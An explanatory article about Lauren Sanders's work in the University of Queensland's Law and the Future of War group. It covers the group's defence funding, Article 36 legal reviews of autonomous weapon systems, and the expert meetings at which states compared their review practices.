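# Lauren Sanders's work on autonomous weapons and military AI in the University of Queensland's Law and the Future of War research group

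## Sanders's role, the research group and its funding

Lauren Sanders is an Australian military lawyer and legal scholar who works on the law of new weapons. In 2021 she held a senior research fellowship at the University of Queensland in Brisbane, in a research group called Law and the Future of War. She and her colleagues there studied how a state can check, before fielding an autonomous weapon, that its forces can use it lawfully, and who is responsible for the harm when something goes wrong. A defence research centre set up by the Australian government paid for part of the group's work.

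### The law behind the research

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Some lawyers prefer to call it the "law of war" or "law of armed conflict", as Shany (2025) notes in *Programmed to Obey*. Many of its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The rule of distinction, which *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) locates in Article 48 of the Protocol, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and to direct their operations only against military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce harm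 to civilians.

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have not agreed on a definition, and the choice determines which weapons the debate covers. The University of Queensland group's explainer *Autonomous weapon systems* (October 2020) compares two approaches. The United States uses a broad definition, close to the one above, which includes weapons already in service such as the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area and attacks the radar transmitters it detects. In 2018 China proposed limiting the term to weapons that nobody can stop once they start and that learn in ways exceeding human expectations. No existing weapon fits that description.

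In the same explainer, the group disputes the argument by some opponents of AWS that the weapons are inherently illegal because a machine cannot distinguish a civilian from a fighter or judge proportionality. The group says this argument treats the weapon as if it were a combatant. It holds that the duties stay with the people who plan and decide on the attack, who must consider the weapon's likely behaviour when they choose it.

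That answer depends heavily on knowing how the weapon will behave, which makes legal review important. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that this is one of the few rules of IHL that apply in peacetime as well as in war. Each state conducts its own reviews. Sanders and Copeland (2020) argue in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that states outside the Protocol must also review their weapons, as part of a wider duty to use only lawful ones, though they accept that what triggers the duty is less clear for those states.

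States discuss further rules in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE), which meets under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and decides by consensus. They agree that IHL applies fully to AWS but disagree on whether to add to it. In November 2026 the Convention's review conference failed to open treaty negotiations after Russia rejected the word "negotiate", as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. States settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving the instrument's legal status open. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. Existing law, and the reviews that states conduct under it, therefore remain the main legal check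 on these weapons.

### From the Army to the university

Sanders earned her first law degree at the University of Queensland and later spent twenty years in the Australian Army as a signals officer and legal officer. According to the university's *Dr Lauren Sanders*, she served in Iraq, Afghanistan and East Timor, advised on domestic counter-terrorism operations and worked as an assistant Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force (ADF). She received the Conspicuous Service Cross for her work as Command Legal Officer in Special Operations Command.

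Her doctorate, from the Australian National University, dealt with universal jurisdiction, the principle that a state's courts may try certain grave crimes, including war crimes, even when the crime, the suspect and the victims have no link to that state. The thesis examined how national, regional and international bodies bring individuals to justice in such cases, which gave her expertise in what happens after a violation. Her later work on autonomous weapons covers this as well as legal review, which happens before a weapon reaches the battlefield.

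Sanders most likely joined the Queensland group between November 2020 and September 2021, when its main funded programme was about two years old. The author note to her article with Damian Copeland, published on 27 November 2020, describes her as an Army legal officer, like Copeland, who had recently completed her doctoral studies. It does not mention Queensland. The note to *Holding Autonomy to Account*, which the two published with the Lieber Institute on 15 September 2021, lists both as Senior Research Fellows in the Queensland group.

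*Lauren Sanders*, a short biography on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives her research focus at the university as export controls, the arms trade and sanctions as they apply to autonomous military systems. She remains in the military as a reserve legal officer. In that role she is on the principal writing team for the ADF's manual on the law of armed conflict, and she teaches at two military law centres.

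### The programme and its money

Rain Liivoja, a professor at the Queensland law school, leads Law and the Future of War. The group's interests extend beyond weapons, and some predate its defence funding. Liivoja was already publishing on the biomedical enhancement of soldiers in 2018. The defence-funded part of the group's work was the Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems, which Liivoja led jointly with Jai Galliott of the University of New South Wales in Canberra. It ran from January 2019 to June 2024, according to the University of Queensland's *Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems*.

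The money came originally from the Next Generation Technologies Fund, a ten-year government fund for defence research. Defence planned to spend $100–150 million of it on a series of cooperative research centres, which bring companies and universities together on military technology (Defence Science and Technology Group, *Defence CRC*). The first was the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre (TAS DCRC), which the minister announced in December 2017 with a budget of $50 million over seven years (Australian Department of Defence, *First Defence Cooperative Research Centre Formed*, 2017). QUT (2017), another Brisbane university that took part in the centre, described it as potentially worth $121 million, a figure that presumably includes contributions from other members.

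The law and ethics programme was one project within that centre. The University of Queensland's *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019) announced it as a five-year, $9 million study shared by the two universities. If all of that money came from the centre's $50 million, the programme received a little under a fifth of the centre's funding. Most of the centre's work was on other projects. BAE Systems, Thales and Lockheed Martin led its first three research projects, and the minister expected the centre to give Defence "a game-changing capability".

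In the University of Queensland's *Shaping the laws of autonomous military systems*, Liivoja describes the centre as supporting industry in developing "useful gadgets" for Defence, from self-navigating vessels to weapons that operate without a person pulling the trigger in real time. He says the group's role was to help ensure that such systems comply with the law Australia has accepted and the law it is likely to accept in future.

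### What Sanders did in the group

The group divided the subject by type of machine and by legal problem, as the University of Queensland's *Research Papers* shows. Eve Massingham wrote about autonomous aircraft, including the legal importance of staying in radio contact with them. Simon McKenzie studied uncrewed vessels and whether they are ships under the law of the sea. Tim McFarland studied how much human intervention the law requires in an autonomous attack. Brendan Walker-Munro wrote about liability, including whether manufacturers should pay for harm without proof of fault and whether Australian law supports civil claims over autonomous military systems.

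Sanders's largest contribution was on legal review, and she did almost all of that work with others. She wrote the group's main article on the subject, *The utility of weapons reviews in addressing concerns raised by autonomous weapon systems* (2022), with Copeland and Liivoja. She also helped write two versions of a survey of what states had told the GGE about their reviews, as well as reports on expert meetings in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and on workshops about assurance and about responsibility. The meeting and workshop reports record what participants discussed, so the opinions in them are not necessarily hers.

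She also researched subjects other than weapons review. The University of Queensland's list of her works includes a 2022 article on the law of military human-machine integration, and in 2024 she and Penny Saultry published a study of the use of biometric data in military operations.

She also ran much of the group's public work through its podcast, which shares the group's name. McKenzie hosted early episodes, including *The Law of Armed Conflict and New Technology*, an interview with Liivoja. Sanders first produced whole seasons in 2022, and she and McKenzie are its editors and producers. The guests include engineers, psychologists, defence entrepreneurs and activists as well as lawyers, according to the University of Queensland's *Law and the Future of War*. The podcast has covered directed-energy weapons, the future of strategy in the Indo-Pacific and, in one special series, the legal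 questions behind the films *Barbie* and *Oppenheimer*. Some episodes served the research directly, including one in which Renato Wolf, a colleague in the group, discussed who counts as a person who "decides upon" an attack when an AWS carries it out.

### After the programme ended

The funded programme closed in June 2024. The university's law school published the podcast until July 2024, and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security (APILS) has published it since (Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, *Law and the Future of War*). The timing suggests that the change of publisher is connected to the programme's closure. Other work also moved to APILS. Liivoja, Sanders and Natalia Jevglevskaja made a submission to the Australian government on high-risk AI under the institute's name in 2024, and in September 2025 APILS announced its report on a third expert meeting on legal review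 (Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, 2025).

In late 2026 the University of Queensland still listed six members of the group, but three of them, Massingham, McKenzie and Sanders, held honorary or adjunct titles, which usually carry no salary. Sanders, now an Adjunct Associate Professor, has also been a Research Fellow at the university's Asia-Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, named after the doctrine that states must shield populations from atrocities. According to the centre's *Dr. Lauren Sanders*, her work there concerns accountability during hostilities. By mid-2026 she was a director of APILS and of the Justice and Accountability Network Australia, and taught civil-military relations at the Australian National University. The ANU National Security College's *Associate Professor Lauren Sanders CSC* reports that the United Nations has engaged her as an expert consultant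 on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the GGE meets.

### Whether the funding shaped the research

Critics of military research in universities worry more about which questions researchers ask than about falsified results. In *Degrees of Defence*, written for the Australian campaign group SafeGround, Stanley (2025) argued that defence money creates powerful incentives and shapes research priorities, and that the public cannot easily trace it. Stanley named the Next Generation Technologies Fund and the TAS DCRC as channels for that money. The examples come mostly from robotics and engineering and do not include the Queensland lawyers, but the argument also applies to them.

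Their ties go beyond the grant. Sanders and Copeland came from the Army's legal branch. Liivoja has held a visiting post at Australia's foreign ministry and a fellowship at the United States Military Academy at West Point. The ADF convened the 2024 expert meeting, and Copeland, by then a colonel, chaired it (Renato Wolf, Lauren Sanders, Rain Liivoja, Natalia Jevglevskaja and Netta Goussac, *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2024).

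The group usually responded with disclosure notes. The Lowy Institute's *Eve Massingham* names the TAS DCRC as a source of the group's funds and adds that the views are the author's own. Sanders has attached similar notes to her articles, including her 2024 contribution to the *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, and the podcast carries one too. These notes identify whose views are expressed and, in Massingham's case, who provided the funding, but they cannot show whether a different funder would have supported different questions.

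Some evidence suggests that the framing suited the funder. The programme aimed to make autonomous systems lawful and trustworthy, which assumes that Australia will have them. At its launch, Liivoja said that in certain high-risk circumstances such systems "may be more reliable than human decision-makers". The 2020 explainer dismissed "killer robots" as an emotive and sensationalist term. McFarland has written that IHL does not appear to rule out some reliance on machines, a position that JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) places on the permissive side of the debate.

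However, the group was not simply a military one. Massingham had spent ten years with the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, and McKenzie had worked as a researcher at the International Criminal Court. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja wrote a chapter defending humanitarian arguments for arms control. Members also criticised Defence policy in public. In November 2023, for example, Sanders wrote that Australians knew "very little" about their country's weapons exports.

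Sanders also reached her main position without the grant. In a November 2020 article, written before she took the university post, she and Copeland argued that lawyers should take part in a weapon's design, and they named the TAS DCRC as one place to do it. The Army employed her at the time, so the article does not show that she formed this view independently of Defence.

While Copeland was a part-time fellow at Queensland and a serving member of the ADF, he was also a director of International Weapons Review, a legal practice that specialises in reviewing new weapons. In their research, he and Sanders recommend more frequent and more extensive reviews, the service his practice sells. The notes to his interview with Sanders on *Law and the Future of War* list all three roles.

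## How to review an autonomous weapon before it is used

Armed forces that review their weapons already have a procedure for rifles, shells and missiles. In their 2020 article, Sanders and Copeland add to that procedure because they think it leaves out the tasks that an autonomous weapon takes over from its operator. They organise the additional review around six questions.

### The traditional review

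The traditional review has four parts, which the International Committee of the Red Cross describes in a guide for states. As Sanders and Copeland summarise it, the reviewer first confirms that the object needs a review and identifies its normal or expected use. The reviewer next looks for specific bans or restrictions in treaties and customary law, then applies the general prohibitions on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Last, the reviewer considers other matters of law and policy, including the Martens clause, under which "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people where no specific treaty rule applies. The reviewer then recommends that the state treat the weapon as lawful, unlawful, or lawful with restrictions.

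Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens clause is a separate test that a weapon can fail. Buchan thinks state practice does not support treating it as one, and uses the clause only to help interpret other rules. A separate test of humanity could severely limit autonomous weapons that attack people without human control.

The four parts assume that a person will operate the weapon. Sanders and Copeland give the example of a heavy machine gun fired by a soldier. The reviewer examines the gun and its effects, but not whether the gunner will spare an enemy who surrenders, tell civilians from combatants or take precautions before firing, because the law holds the gunner and the state responsible for those things.

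They then imagine the same gun as part of an AWS that fires autonomously in self-defence. Software now does much of what the gunner did, so the reviewer must examine in detail each rule that the gunner would have applied. The review must establish whether the people who deploy the system, and their state, can meet their own legal duties while relying on it.

### When to review, and which parts

Sanders and Copeland first consider when to review a weapon. One review late in the acquisition process may be enough for a traditional weapon, but they want reviewers involved with an AWS from research and design until it leaves service. A field review could deal with small operational changes by building on earlier work. A larger change, such as adding machine learning, might need analysis at the strategic level of government.

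They next ask which components need review. They expected the first AWS to be existing weapons with added software, and mention trials by the ADF and BAE Systems of M113 armoured personnel carriers that can run without a crew. The reviewer of such a system can rely on any earlier review of the weapon and concentrate on the parts that both enable autonomous operation and raise IHL issues. The vehicle and its radio matter only so far as they enable or restrict autonomous operation.

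Buchan similarly treats sensors and software as part of the weapon system when they are integral to an attack, and so would review Israel's Iron Dome air defence system as a whole, from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. Buchan also extends the duty to some military AI that does not fire anything. Israel's Lavender system marks people as possible targets, and human analysts check them before officers decide whom to attack. Buchan counts Lavender as a "means of warfare" that needs review because it informs targeting, and cites the 2022 article by Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders in support. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate falls outside the duty.

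### How to assess the AI, and against which rules

The third question is how to assess the AI itself. Sanders and Copeland want the reviewer to identify each function that directly or indirectly engages IHL and to consider it together with the data it receives and the places where forces will use it. They cite a proposal by Copeland and Luke Reynolds for testing in stages, starting with the code, then virtual trials, then physical ones. Testers would find the system's limits early, and engineers could then improve the software or program it to require a human decision when it reaches those limits.

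Good test results may still leave the reviewer unsure, because developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Buchan warns that without a sound technical explanation, a strong record of telling combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement". Buchan says technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to limit the system to defensive use or stable environments, or require direct human control throughout. If those measures are also inadequate, the state cannot deploy it.

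Sanders and Copeland propose answering the fourth question, which rules apply, with a matrix that sets each relevant IHL rule against the conditions in which the weapon will operate. One line might cover the system's ability to distinguish a civilian object from a particular type of military objective. It would record the data the system needs to recognise the target, the lighting, anything obscuring the view, the distance from the sensor and whether the terrain is open or urban. Engineers can use the matrix as a design specification. Testers then fill in how well the system performs, so the reviewer can see which tasks it can do lawfully and where.

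The matrix has two weaknesses. First, Sanders and Copeland say that the relevant rules for parties to Additional Protocol I are mostly in Parts III and IV of that treaty, but Article 36 covers all international law that binds the state. Buchan gives the example of a mass surveillance system, which would also need checking against the human right to privacy. Second, testers can record only the conditions that somebody has thought of, and an enemy will look for others. Buchan describes attacks in which someone alters the appearance of a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport vehicle.

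### What standard to require

The fifth question is how well the system must perform. Testing produces error rates, but the law on attacks uses words such as "reasonable" and "feasible". Somebody has to decide what error rate satisfies those words, because international law does not specify one.

Sanders and Copeland draw on the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general tried by the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia over the siege of Sarajevo. In their 2020 article, they cite it for a standard of "reasonable belief" that a person or object is a lawful target. In their 2021 article for the Lieber Institute, they say the tribunal applied a "reasonable military commander" standard to decide whether an attack was disproportionate. These are separate legal questions, and a reviewer would need to test for each separately. A system could recognise a tank correctly and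 still be unable to judge whether the expected harm to people nearby was excessive.

The 2021 article also notes that the tribunal considered clothing, activity, age and gender relevant to whether a person is a civilian, and movement, shape, colour and speed relevant to whether an object is civilian. Engineers could train software to detect many of these signs. However, a "reasonable belief" is a person's judgement in particular circumstances, and detecting these signs does not give a machine such a belief. The state must decide how well the machine has to perform before a commander may rely on its classification.

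A single accuracy figure is not enough for a review, because a system with the same accuracy can produce a very different proportion of false alarms in different places. In an invented example, not taken from Sanders and Copeland, an area contains 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military, and a system classifies 97% of each kind correctly. On average it flags 9.7 of the 10 military objects and 29.7 of the 990 civilian ones, so only about a quarter of the objects it flags are military. If half of the objects in the area were military, 97% of those it flagged would be. The reviewer therefore needs to know how common military objects are where the weapon will operate. Sanders and Copeland do not mention this among the conditions to record, but their matrix could easily include it.

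In 2021 the two authors asked whether a machine must perform as well as a human or better. They thought a state that relied on an autonomous weapon to identify civilians would have to require it to perform at least as well as a human. They also expected the required level to be higher in a complex city than in a remote, uninhabited area. But they called a higher standard for machines "fraught", and doubted whether anyone could determine that a machine performs as well as a person would in the same situation, because armed conflict is so varied and uncertain.

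*Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* goes further and argues for comparing people using an AWS with people using weapons without autonomy, rather than comparing machine and human reliability directly. It considers laboratory figures insufficient because reliability also depends on who uses the system and in what setting. This comparison is a better test for a legal review, since the law applies to the people who plan and decide on attacks, and a careful operator may catch errors that a hurried one would miss. It is also more expensive, because the trials must include trained troops working under realistic pressure.

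### What to restrict

Sanders and Copeland's last question is which functions the state should prohibit or restrict. They describe a drone that can identify a military objective to the required standard from 300 metres in clear conditions, but only from 30 metres when smoke or cloud obscures the object. The reviewer would recommend restricting the drone's use for that task so that it always meets the standard, rather than rejecting the drone.

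To apply such a restriction, either the software must detect the smoke and hold fire until the drone is closer, or the operator must know the conditions at the target, which may be far away. Sanders and Copeland accept that the state needs "some kind of control mechanism" but do not specify one. Buchan, citing the 2022 article, suggests a checklist for commanders and gives the example of an armed autonomous vehicle that distinguishes people accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. A checklist suits conditions that a commander can see before launch, but is less useful if the weather changes during the mission.

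Reviewers already approve some other weapons with conditions. The 2022 article gives the example of artillery and mortars. Because these affect a wide area, a reviewer may recommend that forces not use them against targets among civilians unless the military advantage outweighs the risk. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* similarly argues that the rule of distinction limits when and where forces may use AWS but cannot justify an outright ban on existing or near-future systems.

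### Copeland's functional approach

Copeland developed these ideas into a fuller method, the functional approach. Copeland's thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, concludes that the traditional review is insufficient for AWS because it does not consider the targeting rules in detail, and proposes a separate "functional review" step for the functions those rules govern. Copeland's book on the method appeared in 2024. The Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security hosted its launch, where Sanders moderated the panel.

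The Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), also by Copeland, explains the new step. For each targeting function, the reviewer identifies the rules that govern it, the standard it must meet and the setting in which the system will perform it. The reviewer then obtains performance data and analyses the legal risk. They also decide how much human control the function needs and confirm who is responsible for it. Testers use realistic scenarios that vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation. The step can come before the traditional review if the weapon is new, or after it if a state is adding AI to a weapon it already has.

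Copeland also divides the weapon's life into three stages. In the informative stage, lawyers tell designers what the state's obligations are. In the determinative stage, which includes the traditional review, the state decides whether the weapon is lawful before anyone uses it in conflict. In the governance stage, the state monitors whether it remains lawful in service.

The method covers mostly the same issues as the six questions, but it gives a ministry a sequence of steps and makes human control part of the legal assessment. The ADF adopted a version of it in a revised internal guide and, in March 2024, planned to test the functional step over the following 12 to 24 months. This shows that a military legal office considered the method workable enough to test, but it is not independent support because Copeland was then the ADF's director of operations and international law.

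### Legal advice during design

Under this approach, lawyers have to work with engineers well before there is a weapon to test. In their 2021 article, Sanders and Copeland say that developers must build design criteria into the system for every function that triggers an IHL obligation, and then test them. Engineers can trace how some neural networks reached an output, but others leave no usable trail. Because the choice of network can be hard to reverse, a state that needs records for an investigation has to ask for them before the developer chooses. In October 2021, Copeland and Sanders returned to the subject in an article for the ICRC's blog about engaging industry, according to the University of Queensland.

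For parties to Additional Protocol I, early review is also a legal duty. Article 36 applies from the "study" of a weapon. Buchan takes this to include research that a state commissions from companies or funds at universities, though a review at that point need not be intensive. The duty in the Geneva Conventions to "respect and ensure respect" for IHL may be a second legal basis for early review. In Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026), Marco Roscini argues that this duty has implications for the design, development and testing of military AI as well as its use.

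However, companies may not get much legal help from their customers. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) found that the British Ministry of Defence had published detailed guidance on the ethics of military AI but very little on the law.

In Law and the Future of War's *Legal review of autonomous weapons*, Sanders and Copeland discussed whether states could simply trust a developer's own review. Under the ICRC's guide, a state that buys a weapon must conduct its own review, whatever the seller or another government says about the weapon's legality. Buchan adds that the buyer may want to use the weapon in ways the manufacturer never considered.

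Early legal advice carries a risk that Sanders and Copeland's 2020 article does not discuss. A lawyer who helped write the specification may be reluctant to find the finished weapon unlawful after years of work and many millions of dollars in spending. A state could reduce that risk by giving the final decision to a reviewer who took no part in the design.

### Swarms

In a swarm, many drones or other machines coordinate as a group. Copeland, Philip Sammons and Sanders applied legal review to swarms in a 2025 chapter that the University of Queensland lists as *An approach to the legal review of autonomous swarms*. Its subtitle refers to the "legal implications for designing thinking swarms", so the chapter continues their interest in bringing law into design. It appeared in Ng's *Thinking Swarms*, an open-access book that began with a consultation with people from universities, industry and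 government.

Swarms are difficult to review one component at a time. Each drone may pass its tests while the group behaves in ways those tests didn't reveal, because the drones respond to one another. Buchan classes the use of AI-enabled drone swarms as a method of warfare, which needs its own review. The reviewer would therefore need to test the whole swarm, at different sizes and with some drones lost or cut off.

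Even good trials may not be enough for a weapon to pass review. In *Regulating armed swarms under international law*, Pollard (2024) treats a swarm as a form of bombardment and assesses whether it is lawful at the time military decision-makers authorise its deployment. On that basis, Pollard concludes that a significant number of autonomous swarm deployments would violate the rule of proportionality. If Pollard is right, a reviewer could approve most swarms only with tight limits on where and how long they operate, so that the commander can estimate the harm to civilians before launch.

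### Systems that learn in use

Many AI systems learn only during development and then stay fixed until someone updates them, but others could keep learning in the field. In their 2020 article, Sanders and Copeland say that weapons that keep learning will need continuing legal review to assess the changes the system makes to its own operation, but they do not explain how the reviews would keep up with those changes.

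Others in the Queensland group have argued that reviews after deployment are lawful only within limits, because a review is supposed to prevent unlawful use. If a weapon learns a new behaviour on Monday and the reviewer examines it on Friday, forces have used an unreviewed weapon for four days. To avoid this, each review must cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next one. For a complex system on a changing battlefield, that may be impossible unless engineers restrict what it can learn. They might let it learn to aim ahead of a moving vehicle, for example, but not to attack closer to civilians than the original review assumed. Each machine in a large force may also learn something different, and reviewers may not be able to reach any of them during combat.

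This argument considerably narrows Sanders and Copeland's proposal. Repeated review can work only if the system's learning has firm limits before its first deployment. Without those limits, more frequent reviews would not solve the problem.

Buchan objects to continuous review for a different reason. Article 36 covers "new" weapons, and Buchan thinks an existing weapon becomes new only after a material change. Modifying defensive cyber software to pursue an enemy on the enemy's own networks would require a new review, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. Buchan cites the 2022 article and Australia's guide as taking the opposite view.

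In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Copeland's governance stage requires the state to monitor the weapon, but not necessarily to repeat the full review each time. Buchan's approach also requires monitoring if the weapon learns, because a material change could then happen without anyone ordering it. The disagreement matters more for ordinary systems with fixed software, where Buchan's reading would save states a lot of work.

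Buchan's doubts about reviews in the field are harder to answer. Commanders and their legal advisers may lack the technical knowledge to review AI and may be unable to reach experts who have it. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* (McKee and Colclough, 2025) describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the targeting software stops recognising the tanks as military objectives. Forces may need to update the software within hours. Although the update is technically small, it may be unsuitable for the quick field review that Sanders and Copeland proposed, because it changes how the weapon identifies targets. Software retrained to attack vehicles covered in tyres might also attack a civilian lorry carrying them. A state could prepare by reviewing a range of permitted updates in advance and keeping a set of civilian vehicles for testing, so that troops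 would only have to check that a new version stayed within that range.

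## Comparing how states conduct reviews

In their 2020 article, Sanders and Copeland accepted that legal review was less useful as a check on autonomous weapon systems because few states carried out reviews and there was no standard method. Over the next few years, Sanders and others in the Queensland group collected governments' public statements about their reviews, then reported on meetings at which officials compared procedures.

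### What states told the GGE

Rosie Cavdarski, Sanders and Liivoja examined all the written submissions states made to the GGE between 2013 and 2023, and some from other participants, such as the ICRC and the European Union. They published two versions of their report in 2023. Sanders and Cavdarski summarised the results in *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024), on the Lieber Institute's blog, Articles of War.

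The authors sorted the material into six themes: the nature of the duty to conduct reviews, the standards for reviewing AWS, the relationship between reviews and other forms of regulation, transparency and information sharing, the modifications that require a new review, and the independence of reviewers. Within these themes they identified 18 narrower points for states to discuss.

Sanders and Cavdarski found "little nuance or development" in what participants said about legal reviews over the whole period. States differed mainly in how they conduct reviews and in which legal obligations they have accepted.

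A survey of this kind records what governments chose to tell one another. It may miss states that keep detailed procedures confidential and include states that praise reviews in Geneva but have never carried one out. In Articles of War's *AWS Legal Review Series*, Liivoja writes that only a handful of states appear to review their weapons and that fewer still have published a review. Few governments sent the GGE detailed papers on the subject, and he names Argentina, Australia, and the Netherlands and Switzerland, which wrote jointly.

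The survey is therefore better evidence about the diplomatic debate than about what ministries do. Liivoja reports that while the GGE was meeting, Estonia and Finland formalised their review procedures, France issued instructions for its reviewers, and several other states updated their guidelines. He thinks the GGE's discussions encouraged these changes, though he accepts that causation is hard to separate from correlation.

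He is also more positive than Sanders and Cavdarski about the debate. In the GGE's early years, states that wanted to ban or limit AWS distrusted legal reviews, partly because the strongest supporters of reviews opposed any new treaty. By 2023 both camps had agreed on a paragraph about what a review of an AWS should consider. The two accounts are compatible, since governments can accept a common text without saying anything new in their own papers.

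### The Sydney meeting of March 2023

The ADF held an expert meeting in Sydney from 28 to 30 March 2023 and used the survey as a starting point. Government officials, academics and people from industry revised the 18 points and expanded them into 30 "elements of possible good practice". The list is an appendix to the meeting report by Netta Goussac, Jevglevskaja, Liivoja and Sanders. It is not binding, and a year later Sanders and Cavdarski still described it as "nascent".

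The participants also identified several points at which autonomy causes difficulty for existing procedures. Each leaves a state with a choice.

States' reviews can differ in scope. Autonomy belongs to particular functions, which may be spread across several connected systems. If a drone attacks targets selected by software on a distant server, a state could review only the drone, or everything involved in choosing and attacking the target. The wider review costs more but could find errors that begin outside the drone.

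A state may approve an autonomous weapon system for general use or only for the settings in which it has tested the weapon. General approval gives commanders more freedom but rests on weaker evidence.

Participants discussed where a legal review ends and operational legal advice begins, because the weapon or its surroundings may change after deployment. For example, if a state has approved an AWS for open desert and a unit wants to use it near a town, the state could send the question back to the reviewer or let the commander's legal adviser decide. The adviser can answer faster but may not have the test data.

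States also have to decide which modifications require another review. Reviewing every software update could overwhelm a small legal office, but a state that reviews only major redesigns could miss an important change.

Independence, one of the survey's six themes, involves a similar trade-off. Reviewers outside the organisation that buys weapons are freer to reject a weapon but are likely to get technical information later.

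The meeting took no position on whether states should negotiate a treaty. Participants also considered whether some supposed problems with autonomous weapon systems are common to all weapons reviews. This matters for spending because a ministry without trained reviewers needs them before it designs a special procedure for autonomy.

### The meetings of 2024 and 2025

The second meeting, also in Sydney, ran from 16 to 18 April 2024. The experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore, Switzerland, Sweden and Norway. In their report, Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja, Jevglevskaja and Goussac say that government experts described their national practices on the first day. Later discussion covered how legal review fits with a state's other processes, the need for several kinds of expertise, the role of industry and the security of the weapons.

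Some of the discussion was about terminology that has practical consequences. For example, "legal review" can mean a procedure or the decision it produces. Two states may follow nearly identical procedures and reach opposite decisions about the same weapon because they have joined different treaties. Participants also distinguished reviewing a weapon from reviewing a method of using it. A drone may pass review as a weapon even though one way of using it would be unlawful.

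The report describes the eight participants as a community of "like-minded" states, which did not include Russia, China or Israel. Agreement in Sydney is therefore weak evidence that the wider GGE would accept the same practices. Legal review also remains "far from universal", according to the report.

They dealt with the good practices separately, and APILS released a draft of them in August 2024. Australia also took the work back to the GGE that year in a working paper on its expert meetings. The paper appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

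The Australian government convened the third meeting with APILS in Geneva on 10 and 11 March 2025. According to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the aim was to improve state practice by having states voluntarily share their national procedures. Officials again gave presentations on the first day. The meeting then covered how the ICRC, civil society and academics were supporting national reviews. The report credits people from APILS, the University of Queensland, a foreign ministry, the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

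### What states can share

The 2023 meeting concluded that greater transparency and information sharing were key to getting more states to conduct reviews, as The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot* notes. Sanders and Cavdarski suggest a permanent mechanism for this. They think it could help states that have a duty to review weapons but no procedure, and states that have not yet adapted their procedures to autonomy.

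They also see reviews as a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces suspicion between states. How much confidence a review creates depends on what the state discloses. Publishing the procedure is fairly safe and lets others see who conducts the review and which rules they apply, but it does not show whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon. Publishing a decision about a particular weapon would be more informative. The test results behind the decision would be the most useful to other governments, but an enemy could use them to learn in what light or at what distance the weapon fails. Companies may also object because the results could reveal how their products work.

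These concerns have kept the commitments weak. In its 2023 report, the GGE said only that exchanging best practices "could enhance" reviews. The three expert meetings probably achieved about as much as military lawyers can without new instructions from their governments. The meetings created a place to compare procedures, but no state has to attend, and nobody can check a colleague's account against the confidential file.

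### Whether reviews can replace new rules

In their 2022 article, Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders concluded that existing law can regulate autonomous weapon systems. In 2024, Sanders and Cavdarski made the more limited claim that reviews are no "panacea" and should be part of a wider set of measures, whatever states decide about a treaty.

Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty provision, argues that national reviews are not enough on their own to address autonomous weapons. In its April 2016 briefing paper, *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the group objects to leaving the decision to the states that want to acquire the weapons. Each state would interpret the law for itself, and one state's narrow reading could allow a weapon that others consider unacceptable. The group adds that reviewers examine one weapon at a time,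 whereas its main concern is a general loss of human control over force. Because that concern is partly ethical and political, the group thinks it inappropriate to leave such decisions to weapons reviewers.

The paper also argues that an international agreement would be more direct than building review capacity around the world, which would take a great deal of work because only a small minority of states were known to conduct reviews. Sri Lanka's statement to the GGE in May 2023 supports the point about capacity. Sri Lanka favoured legal reviews and wanted them to cover human rights law, but warned that reviewing AWS would need considerable money and many kinds of expertise (Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka, 2023).

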